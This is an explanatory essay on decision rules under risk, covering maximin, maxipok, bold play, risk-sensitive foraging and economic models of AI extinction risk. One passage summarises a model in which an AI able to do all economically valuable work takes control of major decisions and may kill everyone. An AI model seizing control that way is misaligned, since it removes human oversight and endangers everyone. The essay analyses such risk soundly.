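Leximin sets aside the shared worst outcome of 0 and compares the second-worst outcomes, which are 0 for Fast, 25 for Slow and 30 for Abstain. It therefore ranks the three options in the opposite order to maximax. A tie between worst outcomes does not by itself favour optimism, because the rule used to break the tie can be as pessimistic as maximin.

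However, leximin is sensitive to splitting states, which can determine whether it selects the cautious option here. Suppose the two possible states are a plague and an accident. Fast yields 100 in the plague state, because the technology stops the plague, and 0 in the accident state. Abstain yields 0 in the plague state and 30 in the accident state. Both options have a worst outcome of 0, so leximin selects Fast because its other outcome is higher. If the chooser distinguishes two kinds of accident, the options become (100, 0, 0) and (0, 30, 30), and leximin selects Abstain. Nehama rejects breaking ties by the second-worst outcome for this sort of reason, since it would make a player act differently in two situations that she cannot tell apart.

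In the original table, the Laplace rule and minimax regret both choose Slow, which has the highest average (35) and the smallest maximum regret (20). Each of the three options therefore has at least one rule in its favour, and the case for Fast is only as strong as the case for judging options by their extreme outcomes alone.

### Changing the risk from 1 to 99 per cent

Suppose instead that the chooser knows some probabilities. If humanity survives, Fast has a utility of 100 and Abstain has a utility of 30. Extinction has a utility of 0, and abstaining carries a 1 per cent chance of it. If Fast also carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, its expected utility is 99, against 29.7 for Abstain. If Fast carries a 99 per cent chance, its expected utility falls to 1. Maximax and every Hurwicz criterion with a positive optimism weight rank Fast above Abstain in both cases, because the best and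 worst outcomes of each option don't change.

Defenders can reply, as with Schwarz's bets, that these rules are only for ignorance. But then the argument from a shared worst case no longer applies once the chooser has any useful information about the chance of extinction, which she may have without knowing any numerical probabilities. In the original table, Fast ends in extinction in both the difficult and hopeless states, while Slow and Abstain do so only in the hopeless state. Fast is therefore at least as likely as the others to end in extinction, whatever the probabilities are. Rules based only on best and worst outcomes cannot take this into account.

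### Bostrom's alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom faced the same problem when he asked how people should act on existential risks. He defined these as risks of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, points out that nobody can eliminate such risks completely. A change in the vacuum of space, triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, could destroy humanity at any moment. Maximin then recommends whatever brings the greatest benefits on the assumption that extinction is imminent. In his words, it implies that "we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow." (He exempts the principle of the same name in welfare economics, associated with John Rawls, which favours the worst-off group in society.)

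In Bostrom's version, the worst outcomes differ slightly because extinction after a party is a little better than extinction after years of work on safety. Suppose work has a best outcome of 100 and a worst of 0, while partying has a best of 30 and a worst of 0.1. Maximin selects partying, but any optimism weight above 1/701 is enough to select work. A little optimism gives the sensible answer, though Bostrom's own solution is to use probabilities.

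Bostrom's maxipok rule is to "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. This is the same as maximising expected utility after giving every okay outcome a utility of 1 and every disaster a utility of 0. If one option has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and another has an 80 per cent chance, maxipok selects the first, however good the second option's best outcome is. The chooser needs to know only which option is more likely to avoid disaster, which is less than expected utility requires but more than anyone knows under ignorance. Bostrom thinks such decisions have to rest on the best current subjective estimates of the risks, so he does not treat them as choices under ignorance.

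A pessimistic rule can lead to much the same choices as maxipok without Bostrom's division of outcomes into okay ones and disasters. Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, constructs a variant of maximin in which each outcome is infinitely worse than the next one up the scale, and the chooser ignores differences that are infinitely small relative to the total. If two gambles have the same worst outcome, she prefers the one less likely to produce it. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is then better than a 99 per cent chance, whatever the other outcomes are. When every option carries some risk of extinction and no other disaster counts as existential, this variant and maxipok agree.

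In the table, maxipok rules out Fast as long as the difficult state has a nonzero probability. But it cannot rank Slow against Abstain if all their positive outcomes count as okay, because both avoid extinction in the same two states.

### How good the surviving futures are

Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi object to this indifference in their paper *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies humanity's long-term prospects. In their main example, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. Maxipok favours the world government, although it is the worse option in expectation.

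To separate the two effects, MacAskill and Assadi write *P* for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* for the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With catastrophe worth 0, an action *x* improves on a baseline *b* by

(*Pₓ* − *P_b*)*K_b* + *Pₓ*(*Kₓ* − *K_b*).

The left-hand term is the gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the right-hand term is the gain or loss from a change in the quality of futures without a catastrophe. If the baseline future is worth 100 given survival, the world government gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 from safety and loses 1 × 5 = 5 in quality, for a net change of −4.

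Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Dichotomy could hold if every decent civilisation eventually converged on a near-best society. But a permanent dictator might understand what was good and not care. Dichotomy could also hold if value had an upper limit low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach. MacAskill and Assadi answer that badness seems to have no similar limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously. They also object, more generally, that different groups may divide up the resources of space and use them well or badly, so the future could have almost any value between the two extremes.

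These differences can rival extinction in importance only if they last. MacAskill and Assadi think the chance that some values, institutions or distributions of power will become effectively permanent this century is at least as high as the chance of extinction. Much of their practical case depends on this estimate, which is hard to check. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and he later wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful when likely futures vary continuously in value. The world-government example proves that maxipok can give the wrong answer, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

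The objection supports maximax only a little. It makes the quality of non-catastrophic outcomes matter again, but through their average, whereas maximax considers only the best one. In the table, maximax always prefers Slow to Abstain because Slow's best outcome is 80 and Abstain's is 30. On MacAskill and Assadi's measure, Slow is better only if the favourable state has more than 1/11 of the combined probability of the favourable and difficult states. Below that share, Slow's 25 in the difficult state pulls its average below Abstain's 30.

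The argument for Dichotomy closest to maximax is that the best uses of resources may be over a thousand times as valuable as almost all other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. If it is true, the chance of a near-best future may dominate every other consideration, but a sensible chooser would still want to know how large that chance is. MacAskill and Assadi's common-sense intuitions are firmly against ignoring its size. They think no better future would justify trading a guaranteed utopia of a hundred billion free and happy people for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction. Maximax recommends the trade. If the utopia also carried even the slightest risk of extinction, every Hurwicz criterion with a positive optimism weight would recommend it too.

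## When only a long shot can reach the goal

MacAskill and Assadi reject trading a guaranteed utopia for a remote chance of something better. But some people have no guaranteed success to give up. A debtor who has only 10 units of money and needs 20 by tonight gains nothing by keeping the 10 safe if her creditor insists on the full amount. She should take whichever option is most likely to get her to 20, even if it loses money on average.

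### Bold play

Savage, who had earlier introduced the regret rule, studied this problem with Lester Dubins in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. In Shepp's (2009) telling of their story, the mafia will kill the gambler unless she repays her debt, and the casino offers only one kind of bet, which favours the casino.

Suppose each bet doubles the stake with probability 0.4 and loses it otherwise. If the debtor stakes all 10 units at once, she reaches 20 with probability 0.4. If she bets one unit at a time until she has either 20 or nothing, her chance is

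1 / (1 + (0.6/0.4)¹⁰) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 per cent. Bets of 5 units at a time give her 31 per cent.

Small bets do badly because every unit she stakes costs her 0.2 units on average. She ends with either 20 or nothing, so her average final fortune is 20 times her chance of success, *P*. If she stakes a total of *S* units on average, then 20*P* = 10 − 0.2*S*, which gives *P* = 0.5 − 0.01*S*. With a single large bet she stakes only 10 units, but with one-unit bets she stakes about 48 on average, because she bets much of the same money again and again.

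With a 0.6 chance of winning each bet, the sign changes and *P* = 0.5 + 0.01*S*. The debtor now wants to stake as much as possible in total before the game ends. Betting one unit at a time succeeds about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the single bet. Dubins (1998), in *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities*, showed that betting one unit at a time, known as timid play, is optimal whenever every bet has a win probability of at least one-half.

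In bold play, the gambler stakes her whole fortune or the amount she still needs, whichever is smaller. With 15 units she would stake 5, and if she lost she would still have 10 for a second attempt, so her chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Dubins and Savage proved that when the win probability is fixed and below one-half, no strategy reaches the goal more often than bold play. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* restates this result, and Chen et al. note in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* that it extends to other odds as long as the bet is no better than fair. Other strategies can sometimes do equally well. A gambler with 3 units whose goal is 8 can stake all 3, or stake 1 and play boldly from then on, and either way she succeeds 25.6 per cent of the time.

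Bold play may also stop being optimal when the rules change. If the casino limits each stake, bold play up to the limit remains optimal when the limit is the goal divided by a whole number, such as 5 units for a goal of 20. With a limit of 6, it may not be optimal, according to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*. Dubins found that bold play can also fail if the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has. A losing game with a fixed goal therefore generally favours large stakes, but the best size depends on the game.

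### The threshold rule

Many choices don't consist of repeated bets, but the chooser can estimate each option's average result and how widely the results vary. Suppose the results follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of reaching a target *T* is then

1 − Φ((*T* − μ)/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its mean. The chance rises as the fraction falls, so the chooser should minimise (target − mean) / standard deviation. Take a safe option with mean 8 and deviation 1, and a risky one with mean 7 and deviation 4.

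| Target | Safe option succeeds | Risky option succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% | 22.7% |
| 6 | 97.7% | 59.9% |

The risky option is worse on average, but it's about ten times as likely to reach the higher target. The better choice switches at a target of 8⅓, where each option succeeds 37 per cent of the time. For targets between 8 and 8⅓, the safe option is still better even though its average is below the target, because the risky option's lower mean reduces its chance of success more than its wider spread raises it. The switch comes exactly where the average meets the target only when the two means are equal.

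The formula can mislead when results are not normally distributed. An option that yields 9 with probability 0.9 and −11 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 6. For a target of 10, its fraction is 0.5, lower than the 0.75 of the risky option and the 2 of the safe one, but the option can never reach 10. The chooser needs a better chance of results above the target, and variance from terrible results doesn't provide one.

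### Birds that must survive the night

A small bird in winter has to eat enough by dusk to live until morning. In 1981 Stephens applied the threshold rule to such a bird choosing between two food sources with the same average yield. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) sets out his model. The bird has reserves *x*₀, gains *g* per hour on average and has *s* hours left. It should feed from the more variable source if *x*₀ + *gs* is below what it needs for the night, and from the steadier one if the sum is above that. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule.

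Caraco and colleagues found such a switch in yellow-eyed juncos, a small North American bird, in 1980. In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) described 84 experiments on four birds of a related species. At 10°C with ten hours of light, a junco in his aviaries needed about 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. It ate 163 in the first ninety minutes, which left 602. Caraco then withheld food for one to four hours before feeding the bird at a controlled average rate. If that rate had continued until dark, the best-supplied birds would have received another 900 seeds and the worst-supplied another 270.

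In each experiment one dish held a constant number of seeds, for example 2, and the other held either 0 or 4 with equal probability. The bird had 24 training trials and then 25 free choices. Caraco recorded a preference if the bird chose the same side at least 18 times.

| Food supply | Experiments | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
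| About balanced | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Short | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The switch is weaker support for the rule than it seems. Only three birds took part in each treatment, and the two that experienced both extremes had the ample supply first. The variable dish also never held more than twice the constant amount, so a bird on the short supply that won every gamble would have had 540 seeds by dark, still fewer than the 602 it needed by Caraco's own measure. It could perhaps have survived on less by using up fat. The experiment is good evidence that these hungry juncos gambled, but much poorer evidence that they did so because it improved their chance of survival. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a later version of the rule, which predicts indifference to risk when the energy budget is either very low or very high.

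Later results were mostly unfavourable. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch when experimenters varied the energy budget. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice working for sugar were indifferent to risk, while mice deprived of food or water avoided it, the reverse of what the rule predicts. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in risky patches than in standard ones when travel between patches was short, and equal time in both when it was long. Longer travel made the environment poorer, which removed the rats' aversion to risk but did not make them seek it. The order of choices is also a problem for the rule. An animal that gambles because it is below the threshold is further below it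 after a loss, so it should keep gambling. But rats and monkeys often return to the variable option after a good result, and monkeys have also been found to leave it after a bad one.

These failures are evidence against the rule as a description of how animals behave, but they don't affect its arithmetic. They also suggest that its assumptions hold only in special cases. Houston and Rosenström reject the common inference that an animal with low reserves should always take risks. It may do better to play safe if it has time to recover or can save energy by resting. A second goal can also change which option is best. In an example based on theirs, surviving the night is worth 5 and surviving with enough energy to breed is worth 7. A steady food source that ensures survival but not breeding is worth 5. A moderately variable source, with even chances of bare survival and of breeding, is worth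 6. A highly variable one, with even chances of starvation and of breeding, is worth 3.5. The animal should then choose moderate variance, as rufous hummingbirds did in one experiment.

### Pulling the goalie

Sport has sharper thresholds, because a narrow defeat usually counts the same as a heavy one. In ice hockey, a losing team can replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, leaving its net empty. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, used data from the 2015–16 season of the National Hockey League to work out when a team should do this. With both goalkeepers in place, each team had a 0.65 per cent chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When one team removed its goalkeeper, its chance rose to 1.97 per cent and its opponent's to 4.30 per cent.

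The move therefore worsens the team's goal difference on average. With unlimited time it would be a mistake, because one team would eventually score, and the team with the empty net would score first only 31 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent. With one minute left, however, most likely nobody will score and the trailing team will lose. At these rates, a sixth attacker raises the trailing team's chance of getting the next goal before time runs out from just under 4 per cent to about 10 per cent.

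Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps, comparing the league points a team could expect with and without its goalkeeper. They found that a team one goal down should pull the goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two goals down with 13 minutes left. Coaches typically waited until the last minute or so. In the model, optimal timing gains a team about 0.05 points per game over never pulling the goalkeeper, or roughly 4 points over a season, which would have taken two more teams into the playoffs. If all scoring rates were half as high, a team one goal down should pull the goalkeeper with more than twelve minutes left, because a team that needs a rare event has to start trying for it earlier.

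The exact times are less certain than the advice to pull the goalkeeper earlier. Because coaches rarely did so, the scoring rates must come largely from the closing minutes of games, and they may be different with six minutes to play. Other studies that Asness and Brown list give times from about a minute and a half to eight minutes, partly because they use older data or take account of where the puck is, but all of them recommend pulling the goalkeeper earlier than coaches usually did. Waiting until the last minute would be about right only if the sixth attacker were 60 per cent less effective than the data suggest.

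Asness and Brown think coaches wait because they are rewarded for looking competent. A coach who takes off his goalkeeper with ten minutes left and loses 0–5 faces harsh criticism, while one who waits and loses 1–2 can call it a close game. His own threshold is to avoid blame, and the cautious choice serves it well. (The opposite can happen in a firm close to bankruptcy, which may gamble too much because its creditors bear the further losses.)

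### Death with dignity and playing to your outs

The hockey coach knows roughly how often each choice succeeds. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed desperate strategies in a case where nobody knows how often each would succeed. He argued that humanity had almost no chance of solving AI alignment, the problem of building advanced AI systems whose goals are compatible with human survival, and proposed that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the log odds of survival, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that humanity survives. On this scale, going from one chance in a million to two in a million counts as much as going from one chance in three to one in two, so someone who makes a tiny improvement can still feel that the work matters.

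When plans have known chances of success, the scale makes no difference to the choice, since the plan with the highest probability also has the highest log odds. The scale does matter if someone averages log odds over uncertain results. Suppose one plan would make the chance of survival 0.2 per cent, and another would make it either 1 per cent or one in a million, with equal probability. The second plan gives humanity a chance of about 0.5 per cent overall, more than twice as high. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of about one in ten thousand, so a person who maximised that average would choose the first plan, which is more likely to end in extinction. The scale may help with motivation, but probability is the better guide to action.

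Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy for the sake of argument but objected to the attitude. He found talk of dying demotivating and preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind asks which cards, called "outs", could still win her the game. She then plays as if one of them will come, however unlikely that is, because trying to limit her losses would almost always mean losing anyway.

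Yudkowsky had already warned in his essay against a tempting misuse of this reasoning. Someone with a clever scheme may say that everyone is doomed unless it works, so she may as well assume that it will. People seldom stop at one such assumption. If three independent assumptions each have a 20 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 1 per cent, and someone who plans around them has almost certainly planned for conditions that don't hold.

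A little arithmetic separates the sound version from the misuse. Let *A* be the convenient fact. A plan's chance of success is

P(*A*) × P(success if *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(success if not *A*).

If no plan can succeed without *A*, the right-hand term is zero for every plan, and the plan that is best if *A* is true is also best overall. The card player is in this position when only one card can save her. But suppose *A* has a probability of 5 per cent. One plan succeeds 60 per cent of the time if *A* is true and never otherwise, and another succeeds 20 per cent of the time if *A* is true and 10 per cent otherwise. Someone who assumes that *A* is true will choose the first plan, whose overall chance of success is 3 per cent, over the second, whose chance is 10.5 per cent.

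Ladish drew much the same distinction, between unlikely things that are comfortable to assume and things that must happen to avoid extinction. He added that playing to your outs doesn't justify crazy or violent plans, most of which would fail. This didn't reassure several commenters on his essay, who pointed out that a card player knows what is in her deck, but people facing a new danger don't know all their outs and may destroy some they have missed by pursuing the ones they can think of. One out may be that the situation is less bad than it looks, in which case ordinary sensible play is better than a desperate gamble. Another commenter noted that plans that do great damage are easier to find than plans that solve the problem, so a few people who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh many who drew the right one. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, though he thought that people drawn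 to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He worried more that constant pessimism would stop people from looking for good plans at all.

*Success without dignity*, a later reply, disputes the premise, arguing that humanity's success is not nearly impossible and that luck alone might be enough. A scheme with a 5 per cent chance of saving everyone is attractive if the alternative has a 1 per cent chance, and terrible if the alternative has a 40 per cent chance. People who underestimate their present chances can therefore accept gambles that make their position worse, just as people who overestimate the gamble can.

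### Why maximax gives different advice

The debtor, the bird and the hockey team can all choose by maximising expected utility, with a utility of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for missing it. Bostrom's maxipok rule does the same with survival as the goal. Although it usually sounds cautious, it would favour developing a technology quickly if that gave humanity a 20 per cent chance of survival and abstaining gave only 5 per cent.

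The recommendation depends on how sharp the threshold is. If the debtor's creditor would take 10 units now and wait for the rest, declining the gamble might have a utility of 0.5. Staking everything would have an expected utility of only 0.4, so she should keep the 10 units.

You can't get this kind of advice from maximax. In the original game, staking everything and betting one unit at a time both have a best outcome of 20, so maximax ranks them equally, although the first gives a 40 per cent chance of survival and the second only 1.7 per cent. It cannot rank the safe and risky options with normal results, since a normal distribution has no highest value. If the debtor applied maximax to money and could also spend her 10 units on a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying 1,000,000, she would choose the ticket, even though she needs only 20 units and has a 40 per cent chance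 of getting them from a single bet.

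## How much risk of ruin a large benefit can justify when the odds are known

The debtor who stakes her last 10 units would have lost them anyway. Most people considering a dangerous gamble do have something to lose, so they have to weigh the prize against the loss. When they know the probability of ruin, expected utility sets an exact limit on the risk they should accept.

### The break-even risk

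Suppose a project can succeed, which is worth *G*, or end in ruin, which costs *L*. Waiting is worth 0. If the probability of ruin is *p*, the project has an expected utility of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. The chooser should proceed when this is above 0, which means when

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 100 and *L* = 400, the limit is 20 per cent, because an 80 per cent chance of gaining 100 exactly balances a 20 per cent chance of losing 400. Doubling the prize raises the limit to 33 per cent, and doubling the loss instead lowers it to 11 per cent. If *G* has no upper bound, a large enough prize can justify any risk short of certain ruin.

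Waiting can be dangerous too. If it ends in the same ruin with probability *q*, and proceeding removes that danger, then waiting has an expected utility of −*qL* and the limit becomes

*p* < (*G* + *qL*) / (*G* + *L*).

With *q* = 0.3 this is 44 per cent, more than twice the earlier figure. (Bostrom's maxipok rule would allow the project only if *p* were below 30 per cent, however large the prize.)

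Proceeding may leave the old danger in place, however. If the two dangers are independent, the chooser then enjoys the benefit only if she survives both, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). She should proceed when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(*G* + *L*) − *L* > −*qL*.

The factor (1 − *q*) cancels, and the limit returns to *G*/(*G* + *L*), or 20 per cent. The limit rises to 34 per cent if the project halves the existing danger to 15 per cent, and falls below 7 per cent if the project raises the danger to 40 per cent. People who defend a gamble because everyone is already in danger therefore also have to show that winning it would reduce the danger.

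### Optimism about known odds

Lara Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility for people who care about risk in a way that neither their beliefs nor their utilities capture. The chooser starts with the utility of the worst outcome. She then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by *r*(*x*), where *x* is the probability of getting at least that improvement. The risk function *r* rises from 0 to 1 as *x* does. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the theory agrees with expected utility. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², an 80 per cent chance of an improvement counts as 64 per cent, and if *r*(*x*) = √*x*, it counts as 89 per cent.

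Option A in the first table has utilities of 100, 0 and −80, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The chooser is sure of at least −80, has an 80 per cent chance of at least 80 more, and has a 60 per cent chance of a further 100. Expected utility is −80 + 0.8 × 80 + 0.6 × 100 = 44, slightly above option B's 40. With the square function, A falls to 7.2 and B to 25.6, so a cautious person may choose B even though she agrees with an expected-utility maximiser about every probability and utility.

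For the project, the condition for proceeding becomes

*r*(1 − *p*) > *L* / (*G* + *L*),

which is 0.8 in the example. If waiting brings ruin with probability *q* and proceeding removes that danger, the right-hand side is multiplied by *r*(1 − *q*).

| Risk function | Limit if waiting is safe | Limit if waiting has a 30% risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² (cautious) | 11% | 37% |
| *x* (expected utility) | 20% | 44% |
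| √*x* (optimistic) | 36% | 55% |
| 1 at every positive probability (maximax) | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |

The Hurwicz criterion also fits this scheme, with *r* equal to the optimism weight at every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Here someone with a weight above 0.8 would accept any risk short of certain ruin, and someone with a weight below 0.8 would accept none.

The main objection to weighting the best case so heavily is that tiny chances of huge prizes would decide everything. Someone following maximax, for example, would give up a guaranteed utopia for a remote chance of something better. The square-root function is milder, but it still gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of one in a thousand. Someone who uses it will accept a one-in-a-million chance of winning if the prize is more than 999 times the loss, whereas under expected utility the prize must be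 more than 999,999 times the loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses the St. Petersburg game to show that expected utility also has trouble with huge prizes. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ if that happens on toss *n*. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. Optimistic weights make the problem worse. If the game pays 1.5ⁿ units of utility instead, its expected utility is only 3, but its value under the square-root function is still infinite, so the optimist would give up any guaranteed finite payoff for one play.

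Philosophers have suggested putting an upper limit on utility, or treating very small probabilities as zero. An upper limit helps someone who weights probabilities by their square root. If the limit is 1,000 units, a one-in-a-million chance can add no more than 1 unit. The limit doesn't help a maximaxer. Even if she ignored every chance below one in a million, she would still accept a 99.99 per cent risk of ruin for a 0.01 per cent chance of the benefit.

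### How quickly wealth loses its value

Economists have tried to estimate *G* and *L* for advanced AI, which might make people far richer or kill everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of use is therefore 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

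How long people should run the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. People should then run the AI for 40 years, increasing consumption 55-fold and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not start at all, even when γ is 1. Jones calls both annual risks "completely made up", so the result is useful mainly for showing how sensitive the answer is to these assumptions.

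In his second model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. These are the highest extinction risks worth taking for various benefits:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
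| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 per cent growth because utility has an upper limit. On Jones's scale, death has a utility of 0, life at present consumption has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise utility above 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 for ever, the break-even formula with *G* = 1 and *L* = 6 gives a maximum acceptable risk of 1/7, or 14 per cent. But ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, after discounting, which lowers the maximum to 7.1 per cent. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. An expected-utility maximiser then makes the same choice as a maximaxer. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

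In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find a far lower limit. They assume that an AI able to do all economically valuable work takes control of major decisions, then either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, society should accept an extinction risk of only about one in 100,000 if γ is 2, but 45 per cent if γ is 1.

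The very low figure comes largely from how they set the utility of being alive. They give a utility of 0 to both death and consumption at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people start at about 47,000 times subsistence. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, subsistence would cost $1 a year. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If I use Jones's six instead and keep everything else the same, the limit rises to about 8 per cent.

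That is still below many of the risk estimates they quote, including the 10 to 25 per cent they attribute to heads of AI companies, so the case for caution holds, though it is weaker.

Growiec and Prettner also find that, with γ at 2, society should accept guaranteed extinction only if it is at least 379 years away, or about 85 years using Jones's value of life. They criticise Jones for treating the danger as a single event, since an AI that behaves well at first may become dangerous later. If the danger keeps rising with consumption, they find that society should never accept it when γ is 2.

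Both models base their estimates of humanity's attitude to extinction on the risks individuals take with their own lives. Jones concedes that his calculation treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and if they are right, the limits on acceptable risk should be lower.

### Longer lives and future people

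Halving the death rate raises Jones's limit from 4.9 to 29 per cent when γ is 2. In his model, extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can compensate for a much larger risk of death.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares AI development to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today will otherwise die. In its simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping the death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *p* is the probability that the superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *p* must be below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, *p* must be below 33 per cent.

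The 97 per cent figure depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If people discount future years at 3 per cent a year, their remaining life is worth about 18 present years without superintelligence and 33 with it, and the limit drops to 44 per cent. Bostrom also accepts that few people would risk immediate death on a coin toss to double their remaining lifespan. His later models therefore include discounting and a diminishing value for additional years.

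A more serious criticism is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Suppose future generations would exist if humanity either waits or succeeds, and that their lives are worth 12,600 years for each person alive today. Extinction then means losing 12,640 years per person instead of 40, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to just under 10 per cent. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that any judgement of the best timing overall would have to consider other important factors, and he warns readers not to fixate on the numbers. Similarly, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people who want to survive should accept more.

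Giving more weight to future people can justify taking more risk, because they might benefit from longer lives too. When Jones lowers his discount rate so that the future counts for more, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves it. To illustrate the second result, he describes a world in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, so someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction for the longer lives. This assumes that longer lives are available only by taking the gamble now. If a later generation could get them more safely, waiting would preserve much of the benefit.

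### Waiting for a safer attempt

Bostrom's timing models compare the benefit of more safety research with the harm of delay. People with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years have about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year of waiting. If an immediate launch would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a year's delay lowers their chance of reaching a good future by about 2 percentage points. They should wait another year only if safety work would reduce the launch risk by more than that.

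If the launch risk starts at 50 per cent, there is no discounting, and research cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent each year, the best time to launch is after a little over nine years, when the risk is about 19 per cent. If research instead cuts the remaining risk by 90 per cent each year, the best delay is about 20 months. If research cuts it by only 1 per cent each year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting gains too little. Bostrom observes that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch.

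Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. For many settings he therefore recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. The recommendation depends on that burst of progress, which nobody has yet measured, and on developers being able to pause when they need to. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

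Treatments for ageing that arrived without superintelligence could also weaken the argument for haste, because fewer people would die while waiting. Bostrom models this by lowering the death rate before launch to its level after a successful launch. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the best pauses become only moderately longer, but with a 1.5 per cent rate they become much longer in the more dangerous scenarios. He does not estimate how likely such treatments are.

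Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how fast technology as a whole should advance to minimise the total risk of extinction. They argue that faster growth may be safer because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety. The abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), criticises models in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". Jones's model without AI is one of these, since it includes ordinary deaths but no chance of extinction.

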